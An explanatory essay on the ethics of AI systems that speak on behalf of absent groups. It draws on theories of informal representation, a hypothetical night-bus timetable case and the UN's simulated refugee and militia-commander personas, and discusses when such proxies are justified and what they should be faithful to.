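# AI systems that speak on behalf of people who are not in the room

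## What an AI proxy is and who is involved

An AI proxy is an AI system whose statements people treat as the thoughts, wishes or needs of an absent person or group. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it often answers in the first person. Companies, public bodies and researchers use proxies when the people concerned are expensive or dangerous to reach, or when nobody has invited them.

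One use of AI proxies is customer research. Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs compared AI-generated shoppers with 57 American surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for personal-care products. According to Popular AI's *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (2026), the method reached roughly 90 percent of the reliability of the human surveys, though the comparison covered answers to hypothetical questions, not actual purchases. The polling company YouGov (2026) promotes its own "digital twins" to businesses.

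Aid and peacebuilding organisations have also begun to look at proxies. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes Ask Amina, which simulates a refugee in Chad's Metche camp, and Ask Abdalla, which simulates a commander of the Rapid Support Forces, an armed group in Sudan. Other AI systems, called "anthropologist agents", gathered the cultural and background material for both personas. UNU-CPR, the United Nations University centre that ran the project, suggests that such personas might help humanitarian organisations train staff and understand what communities need, but it presents these two as a test rather than a ready solution.

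In deliberation, the proxy speaks during the meeting. While a citizens' assembly (a group of ordinary residents who meet to work out a recommendation) discusses a policy, a language model contributes what absent people might say. *The Empty Chair* presents a tool for this purpose.

### The night bus example and its parties

Suppose a city is changing its night bus timetable and is considering dropping the 3:40 a.m. departure from the office district to save money. It holds public meetings on the plan at seven in the evening, when the night-shift cleaners who ride that bus are getting ready for work or already on their way. So the transport department sets up a language model to answer as a night-shift cleaner. At the meeting, a planner types in questions and reads the answers aloud.

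The cleaners are the *represented group*, because the proxy speaks for them and they are not part of the conversation. The planner is the *asker*. The transport department is the *deployer*, because it runs the proxy and decides where to use it. The councillors and residents who listen, and who may act on what they hear, are the *audience*. These roles can overlap. The planner works for the department, so the asker and deployer are nearly the same here, but they would be separate if a software company ran the proxy and the city only paid for access. A planner who consults the proxy alone is both asker and audience.

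Political theorists have a longer list. In 1967, Hanna Pitkin defined representation as making present again, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* lists seven components of almost any case: someone who represents, someone represented, the thing represented (such as a preference or a need), the activity, a setting, an audience, and something left out. The asker is not a separate component. This does little harm with a human spokesperson, who can always change the subject. But a language model mostly responds to what someone types, so the asker strongly influences what is left out. If the planner asks only about departure times, the answers will probably omit the unlit stop where the cleaners wait. The planner also has a stake in the answers, since "a later bus would be fine" would support the savings the department wants.

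A language model generates each word from the words before it, so an opening instruction such as "You are a 52-year-old woman who cleans offices at night" can make it answer "as" that person. This kind of instruction is called a *persona prompt*. A *digital twin* is a persona built from detailed information about one real person. A *synthetic sample* is a set of AI-generated survey answers used in place of answers from people. The model does not consult anyone while it answers. Its replies come from patterns in its training text and any material the deployer has supplied, and they can mislead in ways that are not visible in any single reply. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study (Smith, 2026), found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

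### Speaking about a group and speaking for it

A person speaks *about* a group when they describe it, as in "Most night cleaners in this city finish between two and four." Speaking *for* the group means making a statement that counts as the group's own, such as "We need the 3:40 bus." Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, separate both from speaking *as* a member, which means expressing the perspective that membership gives. Speaking for a group is the most demanding of the three. When a drug company's spokesperson announces that a vaccine had 95 percent efficacy in a trial, the company has made the assertion and has to answer challenges to it.

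An AI proxy can mix statements about an invented speaker with claims about real people. The reporter in 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* talked to Amina, an AI avatar, who said "I'm hanging in there, yeah" and, a moment later, "we're staying strong". The avatar went on to recount fleeing the Sudanese town of Al Junaynah in June 2023. A listener who knows that Amina is an AI knows that the "I" refers to nobody, but can still take "we're staying strong" as news about the real people living in the Metche camp. At the bus meeting, "I finish at three" is fairly harmless fiction, while "we could manage with a later bus" sounds like an offer.

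Banning the first person would only partly help. "Night-shift cleaners could manage with a later bus" is phrased as a description, but a council with no cleaner in the room may well hear it as the cleaners' position. The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff raised an older version of this worry in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991; published in German as *Das Problem, für andere zu sprechen*, 2023), where she asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She argues that nobody can cleanly separate speaking for others from speaking about them, because speaking for people also conveys information about them, and describing them may in effect mean speaking in their place.

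One of Alcoff's examples closely resembles a persona prompt. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote semi-fictional stories about the lives of Native Canadian women in the first person, as though she were one of them. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to make room because, they said, her writing disempowered Native authors. Nobody had questioned her intentions, and she agreed.

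Alcoff gives two reasons for the worry about speaking for others. First, a speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what they say, and nobody can simply step outside that position. Second, when privileged people have spoken for less privileged people, they have in many cases made the oppression of those people worse. A portrayal can also affect people who never hear of it, because others use it to make decisions. The cleaners, for example, will not hear the proxy's account of them, but they will find the resulting gap in the timetable.

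Alcoff does not conclude that everyone should speak only for themselves, because staying silent can mean abandoning a responsibility to speak against oppression. The advice to speak only for one's own group is also hard to follow, because it is unclear where a group ends. A deployer cannot apply that advice to a language model, which has no group of its own.

### How an audience makes a representative

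Salkin, a philosopher at Stanford, came to the subject partly through Alcoff's essay, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*. Salkin's resulting book, *Speaking for Others* (2024), is about people who speak for groups without being elected or formally chosen, from Martin Luther King Jr. to the one neighbour who can make it to the council meeting. The neighbour may intend only to make a personal complaint, but if the councillors treat it as the neighbourhood's complaint, the neighbour becomes an informal representative.

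Salkin's term for this is *audience conferral*: someone becomes an informal representative when and because an audience treats them as speaking or acting for others in some context. With the role comes what Salkin calls the power to influence, a capacity to shape what the audience believes about the group and its values, interests or preferences. Salkin's own summary of *Speaking for Others* names four kinds of act that confer the role, and the bus meeting could contain all of them:

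- *Ascription*: the audience treats the speaker's statements as though the group had made them. The minutes read "night-shift cleaners accept a later bus".
- *Credibility conferral*: the audience treats the speaker as a credible source about the group. A councillor remarks that the proxy seems to know what these workers go through.
- *Testimonial reliance*: the audience relies on the speaker when trying to understand what members want. The committee is unsure whether cleaners would prefer a later bus or a longer walk, and goes with the proxy's answer.
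- *Invitation*: the audience asks the speaker to stand in for the group where the group's interests are at stake. The chair gives the proxy a slot on the agenda.

People do these things all the time, mostly without reflection. Salkin's *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), which uses the earlier term "audience uptake" for conferral, treats the four as illustrations. An audience need not do all of them, but the more it does, the surer one can be that it has conferred the role. A single person can be an audience, and an audience can confer the role without noticing. The role holds only for that audience in that context, so the bus drivers' union need not accept the proxy as the cleaners' voice just because the councillors do.

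Salkin writes about people and organisations, but applying the account to software is a fairly small extension because the audience performs all four acts. The speaker need not intend to represent anyone or know that they are doing so, and the group need not have agreed. Salkin calls representatives *conscripted* when they do not know of the role or do not want it. A language model can be in a similar position, whatever one believes about machine minds, and the cleaners may not know about it.

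A table of poll results is not a representative, because nobody invites it to take part in a hearing. This is so even though officials find polls credible, rely on them, and ascribe the results to the group, with some justification, since its members gave the answers. An AI proxy is close to the table when a planner uses it privately to draft survey questions, and much closer to the neighbour when it answers "we" at a public meeting.

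A person conscripted to speak for a group can resist. Townsend and Lupin retell the case of Jay, an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia, who told colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves. The colleagues still took Jay's opinions as the Indigenous perspective. A deployer who wants an AI proxy to decline the role as Jay did has to build that in, and the proxy's audience may still treat what it says as the group's view.

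Townsend and Lupin have a stricter view of what it takes to speak for a group. They study official consultations, where organisers often treat whoever turns up as speaking for a community. In Uganda, organisations consulting on a forest programme divided the population into "communities" such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, then invited "representatives" who had no mandate from anyone. Townsend and Lupin think nobody has spoken for the community in such a case, even if the organisers believe otherwise. They report that the main view among philosophers sets three conditions: the group intends to say something, it authorises the spokesperson to say it, and the spokesperson is aware of both. The bus proxy fails at least the first two.

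Salkin answers a similar objection with the example of Ambor, a student who grew up in Jamaica. Her white classmates at an American university turn to her to learn what it is like to grow up Black in the United States. Their mistake is a bad one, because they know where she grew up, but it doesn't prevent them from conferring the role on her. Until they revoke it, what she says can shape their picture of Black American students.

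This dispute matters less for AI proxies than it first appears. Salkin also holds that a representative needs the group's authorisation before making concessions on its behalf. Both sides can therefore agree that the proxy's statement that "a later bus would be fine" doesn't bind the cleaners, and that the council might still cut the 3:40 because of it. Whether the council is entitled to treat the proxy as the cleaners' voice is a separate question, for which Salkin has a different test. The choice between a delegate, who repeats what the represented say they want, and a trustee, who judges what would be good for them, is also a separate question.

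Conferral has to be sincere, but people can fake it to mislead others. During the Montgomery bus boycott, Mayor Gayle had already dealt with King as the boycotters' spokesman. In January 1956, he met three little-known Black ministers from outside King's organisation and told the press that they had reached a settlement. Salkin interprets this as an attempt to make others believe that the ministers represented Black Montgomerians, which Gayle himself did not believe. A transport department could similarly consult a proxy it privately thinks worthless, then tell newspapers that it has heard from the cleaners.

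### Formal and informal representation

Salkin identifies four features that make representation formal, each a matter of degree: a systematic way of authorising representatives, a definite membership among the represented, systematic accountability, and codified norms for the relationship between representatives and the people they represent. A city councillor's role has all four. Voters elect the councillor, ward boundaries determine who the constituents are, voters can remove the councillor at the next election, and law and council rules set out how the councillor must behave.

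The bus proxy has none of them. The cleaners did not choose it. There is no register of night-shift cleaners, so whoever writes the persona prompt decides, perhaps without thinking about it, whether the group includes agency workers or a man who cleans one bank twice a week. Cleaners who dislike what the proxy said have no set procedure for removing it or correcting the record. No code governs dealings between the cleaners and the model, and if a software company is involved, its contract is with the city.

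Most AI proxies are in the same position. The refugees of Metche did not elect Amina, and shoppers cannot withdraw an AI-generated shopper that misstates their toothpaste preferences. The most likely exception is a digital twin of one consenting person, because it is clear whom the twin represents. A contract could give that person the right to correct or withdraw the twin, provided that someone writes and honours it.

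Salkin argues that informal representatives voice interests that elected ones neglect, and that they can be a political lifeline for marginalised groups. Not all informal representation is political, because Salkin reserves that word for matters suited to broad public discussion, which would include a bus timetable but not normally shampoo. But informal representatives lack the checks that apply to elected ones. As Salkin says in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview, "One cannot, after all, impeach the unelected." A human spokesperson can still consult the people concerned and hear their criticism, both of which Salkin counts among a representative's duties. The cleaners will not meet the proxy in person, and unless the department tells them about it, they will not know there is anything to criticise.

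## Deciding whether an AI should speak for the group at all

Since an audience can make a representative out of almost anyone, it needs a way of deciding when it may. Salkin proposes a test and addresses it to the audience, so in the bus example the councillors have to apply it themselves. They can't leave it to the company that sells the model. An audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only if it has concluded four things:

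1. It is reasonable to believe that the speaker knows enough to speak for the group in this context.
2. The speaker is willing.
3. The speaker has the group's authorisation, or would have it.
4. There is no presumption against treating this speaker as the group's voice, or the audience has successfully rebutted it.

Salkin admits that these conditions are difficult to meet. Plenty of human spokespeople would fail too, though usually for different reasons than an AI.

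### The four conditions applied to an AI

The knowledge Salkin has in mind comes from contact or study and covers a limited subject. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, a scholar who has spent a lifetime researching one neighbourhood probably knows enough to speak for its residents about tornadoes. Ambor, the student from Jamaica, would be a reasonable source on Black students at her university if she wrote a well-researched column about them.

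A general-purpose language model is trained on a vast amount of text, but probably very little of it is by or about night-shift cleaners in one city. *Algorithms in the room* (Mills and Sætra, 2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 rated broad occupations such as "doctor" much as people did, but did worse on narrow ones such as "oncologist". The explanation is that the training data contains far fewer examples of the narrow category, so the broad one dominates the model's answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the explanation would still apply to night-shift cleaners.

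The audience also has to be able to judge how accurately the model represents the group. As Mills and Sætra point out, someone who needs such a tool because they know so little about a group is badly placed to spot its mistakes. A councillor who has never talked to a night cleaner can't tell a good imitation from a bad one just by listening, and needs outside evidence, such as a comparison with real cleaners' answers. A neighbouring city's use of the same product isn't enough, because, as Salkin warns, an audience that copies another audience's choice of representative may copy its error.

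Salkin's willingness condition is hard to apply to an AI. A model can produce the sentence "I'm happy to speak for the cleaners", but it can also produce the opposite if instructed to, so neither sentence is much evidence of willingness. Salkin includes the condition so that audiences don't force a burdensome role on a reluctant person. If a language model has no interests that the role could harm, the condition protects nobody, and people may be tempted to skip it.

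But willingness also affects what happens after the meeting. Salkin thinks representatives of a marginalised group must consult it, be open with it and tolerate its dissent, though conscripted representatives can sometimes reasonably refuse such duties. A model can't take on these duties by itself, so an identifiable person or organisation has to carry them out. The transport department would have to agree in advance to tell the cleaners what the proxy said and to hear their objections. If it wants the proxy's answers without doing that work, it fails the condition, even if the model sounds cooperative.

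The cleaners could authorise the AI proxy by voting for it at a union meeting, or the audience could treat it as authorised after concluding that the cleaners would approve it if asked. The second approach is easy to abuse, because the person guessing what the cleaners would accept may be the person who wants to use the tool. Asking the proxy whether the cleaners would approve is circular. Better evidence would be a handful of cleaners who have seen its answers and are content for it to be used.

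Authorisation may be worth seeking even when the department could ask the cleaners about the 3:40 bus directly, because one permission could cover dozens of later questions, and some people might prefer that to dozens of surveys. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, a review of 16 proposals to replace human participants in research and product development with language models, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) allow that communities may want to give up their part, but add that a truly inclusive process would ask them. Authorisation also widens what a representative may do. Salkin gives authorised representatives more discretion over what they say, and in some cases the standing to criticise members who don't follow through on a commitment. Cleaners would probably not want to give a bus proxy that much power, so a sensible permission would be narrow and would name the topics it covers.

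The presumption against a speaker can arise, in one of Salkin's examples, when a society's dominant groups habitually assume that any member of a subordinated group can speak for the rest. A persona prompt can build in the same assumption, since the deployer writes one description and the audience takes the output as what such people think.

Salkin also describes a strong presumption against outsiders speaking for a historically oppressed group without deferring to it, where the oppressors had justified their rule by claiming that the group couldn't govern itself. An outsider can overcome this presumption only by having the group's authorisation and being actively in conversation with its members. An AI is an outsider to every human group, and a model that works from a fixed folder of documents is in conversation only with the asker. An ordinary AI proxy for a formerly colonised people would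 therefore fail the test even if it were very accurate. Night-shift cleaners as an occupation probably don't fit the description, although some of them might belong to a group that does.

The audience's reasons for wanting a representative also matter. Salkin objects when an audience wants one to look concerned, to avoid dealing with the group directly, or to have someone justify how it already treats the group. A department that hopes to cut a bus could easily have all of these motives and may not notice them.

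### When an outsider may speak

Group members are not always the best people to represent their group. Salkin names five contexts that give compelling, though not necessarily decisive, reasons to accept an outsider as a representative. These reasons apply only when the group needs or would benefit from representation and a member is unavailable or a bad choice.

*Restricted access* covers forums that exclude members. The cleaners seem to qualify, since they can't attend at seven in the evening, but the department chose that hour and could choose another. People who can't attend may also be easy to reach by phone, so someone else can deliver their own message. The case for using an AI is much stronger when members can neither attend nor send a message. Albrecht gives the example of the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when interviews and surveys were dangerous and impractical.

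*Burden* applies when representing the group would be too hard on its members. It is hard for a survivor to tell yet another aid worker about fleeing violence, and a simulation could spare them that. Agnew and colleagues found this kind of argument in six of the proposals they reviewed, including one that suggests using models for experiments on what to say to a suicidal person. They reply that a substitute also takes away people's chance to weigh the risks against their own rights. A survivor may want to testify even though it is hard, and only the survivor can make that decision.

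*Discounting* means that the audience would foreseeably find a member less credible than an outsider. Councillors who would dismiss a tired cleaner might listen to an AI proxy because its output looks like data. This would be a sad reason to prefer a machine, and it may not work. Mills and Sætra cite a study in which police officers tended to follow AI recommendations only when these matched what the officers already wanted to do. Councillors who discount the cleaner may likewise discount the proxy unless it says what they want to hear, such as that a later bus would be fine.

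An AI's claim to speak for a group is strongest when the group makes an *explicit request*. Mills and Sætra suggest that a group whose members can't all take part might train its own model to represent their median preference, instead of trusting an individual who may put personal motives first. If a cleaners' association did this, it would also meet the authorisation condition. A median would still miss the needs of a cleaner with an unusual route or a sick child at home, but the group would have chosen that compromise.

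*Risk of exposure* arises when speaking up would reveal that a person belongs to the group and put them in serious danger. Some cleaners might lack legal status, for example. A simulated cleaner exposes nobody, as long as the deployer hasn't built it from one recognisable person's story. But a union officer can also protect the cleaners by reading out anonymous statements that real cleaners have made.

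The same comparison applies to the other contexts. Each offers a reason to accept an outsider, but that outsider could be human. A union organiser, for example, can ring a cleaner after the meeting and discover their own mistakes. To justify using an AI, a deployer also has to show that suitable human outsiders are unavailable or would do worse.

### Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla

UNU-CPR's simulated refugee and militia commander are the best-documented attempt to build AI proxies for people in a crisis. The project grew out of a class Albrecht taught on AI for conflict prevention, according to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025).

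According to Albrecht's working paper, the "anthropologist agents" collected several dozen surveys, reports and articles for each persona, many of them from UN agencies, think tanks and aid organisations. They added a similar amount of cultural material, including literature, folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums. When a user asks a question, the system searches this collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the reply, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. HeyGen, a commercial avatar service that uses OpenAI's models, supplied the talking figures.

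Albrecht suggests that quick answers from Amina could help aid workers make a case to donors about whom to prioritise. Abdalla was meant to give negotiators and mediators practice. Matthew Gault of 404 Media, quoted by People of Color in Tech, found the replies "generic and stilted", as though the system had been trained on UN reports and not interviews with refugees. Much of the material the system searched did consist of reports.

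To test Amina, Albrecht took 20 questions from four surveys that were not in the collection. A reply counted as correct if it matched the respondents' most likely answer. Amina got 16 of the 20 right.

Twenty questions is a small sample. If they were a random draw from everything one might ask Amina, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate, calculated with Wilson's formula, would run from about 58 to 92 percent. The questions were not a random draw, and some of them overlap. Two ask whether most of the refugees are women and children, and three concern reliance on food aid. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, because there are fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence.

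The paper's appendix prints every question and reply. Twelve questions call for a yes or a no, and for ten of them the most common answer was yes. A program that always said "yes" would have got ten right, whereas Amina got eight. Amina made no mistakes on the eight questions that were not yes-or-no, though the marking was generous. On the dangers of the journey to Chad, Amina named three of the four options, including physical assault, the most common answer, and Albrecht counted this as correct.

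Two of Amina's four misses were non-answers about anaemia and measles vaccination, and the other two overstated schooling. Amina said it had received some education in Sudan and that education was important "especially for girls in my community", but 77 percent of women in the survey had received none. It also said its children had gone to school in Sudan before the family fled, but 54 percent of households reported that theirs had not. An agency that relied on these answers might print leaflets that most of the women couldn't read.

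Scoring against the most common answer also hides disagreement. Because 58 percent of respondents had borrowed money, "yes" was the correct answer, and the other 42 percent had no effect on the score. Nearly all the questions are about circumstances, such as what people eat and whether relatives are still in Sudan, and none is about what refugees want anyone to do. Two questions call for a judgement, one on the biggest challenge for children and one on the quality of protection and education assistance. But the answer key for these was based on a figure for school access and a report's own assessment, so the test never compared Amina's judgements with those of refugees.

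One reply raises a further doubt because it sounds like an aid agency. When asked whether most refugees in the camp were women and children, Amina answered that "nearly 90 per cent" were. Albrecht had kept the four surveys out of the collection, but Amina may have got the same statistics from other documents or from the language model's training text. Albrecht calls the test preliminary and warns that Amina might answer differently if asked again.

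The Abdalla persona was not tested for accuracy. In a mock negotiation over aid convoys to El Fasher, it insisted on military escorts, then welcomed monitoring by community representatives, and finally proposed inspection teams that would combine militia members with neutral observers. Albrecht read this as the "tactical pragmatism" of an armed group, but it could equally be the politeness of a commercial chatbot, and a trainee negotiator would have no way to tell. Albrecht also had the two personas discuss what would make life better in the region and found surprising points of agreement, though these are less surprising given that both personas run on the same company's language models.

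UNU-CPR presented the personas at a workshop in May 2025. Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, reports that participants had profound concerns. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of them can tell their own stories. Others said that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life", and worried that the personas might play down real suffering.

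Albrecht replied that this was an experiment. In an interview with 404 Media, he said that the class had only been trying out an idea, according to the news story *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*. He adds that if humanitarian organisations wait until companies have developed the technology, they may lose the chance to shape it. His reply is a fair answer to the charge of rushing a product into use, but it doesn't address the objection that the product is a bad idea. The working paper also goes beyond experimenting with the concept, saying that in some high-risk situations personas can be used "instead of older methods".

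Albrecht's most important recommendation is that refugee-led organisations from Darfur should review and approve a persona like Amina. They should also be able to modify it or direct its development, and their decisions should influence it for as long as it exists. The later article adds a right to reject it. These powers would do much to meet Salkin's authorisation condition, provided that people in the camp trust the organisations. But Amina was already online and open to questions from anyone when the paper made its recommendation.

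### Giving the unheard an AI voice

Albrecht's project is part of a wider argument that AI can bring missing perspectives into decisions. Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, use the term "AI Voice" for AI output that stands in for people or things that nobody hears. They distinguish a right to voice (contributing views and analysis) from a right to decide, and combine the two into four roles.

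| | No right to decide | Right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **No right to voice** | Facilitator: reserves time on the agenda for the absent group's concerns | Optimiser: distributes money or other resources by set criteria |
| **Right to voice** | Consultant: gives advice, and people decide | Collaborator: argues, makes proposals and votes |

The facilitator role is the most limited of these and perhaps the most useful for the cleaners. Software that put "effects on night workers" on the agenda would make the council discuss those effects without inventing anything the cleaners said. Scheuermann and Aristidou see promise even in the voting roles, though they acknowledge that these raise complex ethical questions. As safeguards, they want openness about training data, users who understand how AI works, and the involvement of stakeholders and experts, who would also decide which rights an AI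 gets.

In *AI Agents in Global Governance*, Albrecht (2025) applies the idea to marginalised communities. An AI proxy can respond to a proposal that nobody has put to the community, whereas older software for analysing public sentiment can only measure opinions that people have already expressed. Albrecht argues that because participation is a right in itself and builds trust, proxies should add to it and never replace it, and communities should be able to opt out.

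Albrecht's main defence of personas in the working paper is that their answers may be better than no data where a survey is impossible. Ordinary surveys have faults too. Untrained interpreters distort what people say, and refugees may tailor their answers to someone who seems to control the food supply. A persona might also help an aid worker notice a badly worded question before using it in a camp. But a reader who sees a blank in a report knows that information is missing, and may not realize this when the report gives a fluent answer from Amina instead. Albrecht concedes that more data can do more harm when people use it irresponsibly. So a persona is better than nothing mainly when its users treat its answers as guesses to check.

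Mills and Sætra think the value of a proxy depends on why the group was missing. Some perspectives are "omitted, but not opposed" because decision-makers with limited time and attention didn't think of them. Others are "opposed, whether omitted or not", because taking them seriously would cost money or conflict with what the decision-makers want. A planner who had forgotten that anyone rides the 3:40 could learn something from a proxy. A council that knows about the cleaners but still wants the savings doesn't lack information, and a proxy would mostly help it look as though it had listened. Mills and Sætra call this a "façade of inclusiveness", a phrase they borrow from the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

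A council that has forgotten the cleaners and a council that opposes them can buy the same product and describe it in the same words. How a council reacts when the proxy gives an unwelcome answer can help tell them apart. Mills and Sætra also point to a use of AI that needs no simulation, in which an excluded group uses a language model to understand technical documents and write a stronger submission of its own. The cleaners could do this with the draft timetable and still speak for themselves.

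Agnew and colleagues make the most general case against replacing people with AI. Of the 16 proposals they reviewed, 14 cite speed and scale as reasons for doing so, eight cite cost, eight cite more diverse data and six cite protection from harm. Ten are broadly in favour of substitution, five are mixed and one is critical. The sample leaves out purely conceptual papers, so it represents people who were trying the idea.

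Agnew and colleagues identify some practical obstacles, which they expect technical progress may solve. Models make things up, reflect the attitudes of the period when they were trained, and do badly on minority opinions. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but Agnew and colleagues' main objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate one. Real participants can withhold data, express discontent, walk out or report misconduct to a newspaper. When a simulation replaces them, those powers pass to the developer or disappear.

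They also argue that researchers lose understanding when a model answers in place of people. A researcher interprets a participant's click on a rating scale by assuming that they would see things in roughly the same way in the participant's place. If an alien nudged the mouse, the computer would record a rating, but the researcher would have no grounds for calling it a preference. The argument is weaker where a model's answers have a good record of matching people's on the same kind of question, because a forecast can be useful even if the model has no inner life. It is stronger where the model is describing an experience, such as waiting at an unlit stop at half past three.

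The loss of power matters more when people had more of it before. Someone who would have addressed the council loses much more influence than someone who rates toothpaste in an online survey. Salkin includes *displacement* among the complaints that a represented group can legitimately make, which here means that a real person loses the chance to speak because the proxy has taken their place. If the department had never intended to consult the cleaners, the proxy may displace nobody at the first meeting. But by the third, the minutes will show that the council has "heard from" night workers, and a cleaner who asks for a daytime session will find it harder to get one.

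### Future people and nature

The objection that a group can speak for itself doesn't apply to people not yet born, or to rivers and forests. An AI proxy can't take a place in the discussion that they would otherwise have filled. Scheuermann and Aristidou cite *Future of Nature*, a London exhibition by the conservation charity WWF that used AI to show what the British environment might become under different human choices. They suggest that a speech system could go further and let nature join the discussion directly.

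The facts that remove the objection also remove every check on the proxy, since no one can authorise it or complain about it and there is no survey to compare it with. Scheuermann and Aristidou credit Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind with distinguishing AI output that stays within the range of its training examples from output that extends beyond them. Anything a model says as a person living in 2150 is at best the second kind. It rests on what people have written so far, including their hopes and fears about the future, which future people may not share. People's concerns could change much more over a century than in an example from Agnew and colleagues, who note that a model trained before 2018 would have missed the shift in social media users' privacy concerns that began in March of that year.

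It is still fairly safe to say that future people will need food, clean water and a tolerable climate, whatever their politics. A proxy that sticks to such interests can reasonably claim to know them, but it adds little to a flood map or a crop forecast, and speaking in the first person gives it false authority. "We in 2150 would accept this reservoir" sounds like consent from people who have given none. The problem is worse when an AI speaks for nature. A river has no opinion of a reservoir, so whoever chooses the AI's prompt and documents decides whether the river "objects".

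Living people can lose out here as well. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, Salkin treats Greta Thunberg's speech at the United Nations as informal representation of the generation that will live with climate change. Mills and Sætra mention that Indigenous groups have long protested being left out of climate negotiations or given a token role in them. If a conference gives ten minutes to an AI that speaks for a river, the people who live beside the river may lose that speaking time.

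Scheuermann and Aristidou imagine an AI that represents wildlife as a voting member of a conservation board. This goes too far for a group that can never correct its proxy. A human trustee who votes badly can be questioned by colleagues and dismissed. A proxy for future people or wildlife is easier to defend as an exhibit that provokes discussion, with a named person answerable for its assumptions.

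### An order of preference

For groups that can be asked, the arguments so far support trying four things in order:

1. Ask the group. A planner could ride the 3:40 for two nights with a short list of questions, or phone cleaners in the afternoon. Mills and Sætra make the same recommendation and call it perhaps obvious. It lets the cleaners bring up things that the planner didn't know to ask about, such as the unlit stop.
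2. Ask spokespeople whom the group has chosen, such as the officers of a cleaners' union. They may misjudge their members, but they can go back and check, and members can replace them.
3. Use what members have already said, in complaints to the bus company, earlier surveys or interviews. This material may be old or answer a slightly different question. Even so, real people said it, and a councillor can find out when and in what context.
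4. Simulate, and present the result as a guess. Before this step the deployer should be able to explain why the other three were impossible or too dangerous, and name the person who will take the guess back to the group.

In an emergency there may be no time to go through the list. An aid agency facing an outbreak might have to rely on old surveys and a simulation on the first day, then replace both with people's own answers as soon as it can reach them. Members of a group may also decide, once asked, that they would rather send a proxy than spend their evenings in meetings.

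## Choosing what the proxy must be faithful to

A deployer who has decided to simulate a group still has to decide what the simulation should get right. "Answer as a night-shift cleaner would" leaves open whether the answer should match what cleaners say, what they would say if they had seen the budget, or what would be good for them. Suppose a researcher had interviewed 100 of the city's night cleaners about the 3:40. A proxy for them could aim at any of four targets:

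- *What the group says now.* Sixty-two of the 100 want to keep the 3:40, so the proxy answers "keep it".
- *What the group would say if informed.* Few cleaners know that the bus is nearly empty on Sundays, or that dropping it on that one night would pay for lights at the stop. If they knew, most might give up the Sunday bus.
- *What is in the group's interest.* The right answer is whatever does most for the cleaners' safety, sleep and pay, even if most of them would vote against it.
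- *How the group disagrees.* Sixty-two want to keep the bus, 25 could manage with a later one and 13 have no opinion.

A proxy can hit one of these targets and miss the others, so a claim that it is "90 percent accurate" means little until the deployer names the target. The easiest target to check is what the group says now, because a researcher can ask real people the same questions and compare the answers. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most work on AI representation judges models this way.

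With a larger sample, a researcher can also check the spread of views, which matters because a majority answer can hide whose needs came first. Salkin gives the example of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation whose founders concentrated on voting and dignified treatment in public places. Many of the Black southerners it was taken to represent were sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare even after desegregation. A proxy that gives only the answer of the 62 cleaners similarly hides differences within the group.

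The informed answer is attractive because people often answer surveys without knowing the facts. Its most ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" (2004), the idea that an AI should follow the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to think. But nobody can observe what people would say in those circumstances. The closest we can get to checking is to show a few real cleaners the figures and ask them again.

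Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, note that systems that stand in for voters usually extrapolate from one initial survey, as though people's preferences never changed. Surveying people several times could fix that. But people also change their minds by arguing with those who disagree, and Lazar and Manuali think this exchange is valuable in itself. At the bus meeting, a cleaner might give way a little after hearing a pensioner explain what the savings would pay for, and the pensioner might give way too. A proxy that predicts the cleaner's change of mind makes the cleaner's concession without that conversation, and the pensioner doesn't have to compromise.

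### Delegates and trustees

The conflict between what people say they want and what is good for them is older than AI. A delegate follows the expressed preferences of the people they represent, while a trustee follows their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate position most strongly with James Madison, who warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". If representatives may be foolish or self-serving, their constituents' preferences are a useful check on them.

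Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774. Bristol had just elected him to Parliament, and his fellow member had told the voters that their instructions should bind a representative. Burke disagreed. He thought a representative should give constituents' wishes great weight and always put their interest before his own. But a representative also owed them his judgement, and would betray them if he gave it up to follow their opinion. Burke argued that lawmaking was a matter of reason, and that it made no sense for people to decide when they were perhaps 300 miles from those who heard the arguments.

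An AI proxy does receive information that the cleaners lack, such as the costings the planner types in. But the cleaners, unlike Burke's constituents, cannot vote out a representative whose judgement they dislike. According to the editor's note in an edition of Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke acted against his constituents' wishes on several issues, saw that he could not win in 1780, and withdrew.

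Burke also believed that a member of Parliament should serve the whole nation, even against the interests of the town that elected him. A proxy built on that principle might tell the council that the cleaners should give up their bus for the sake of the city's finances, an argument the planner already makes. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, separates three questions that the old debate treats as one: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement they use, and how much they respond to sanctions. A proxy could use its own judgement and still aim only at the cleaners' good, so the deployer should specify both whose judgement it uses and whose good it aims at.

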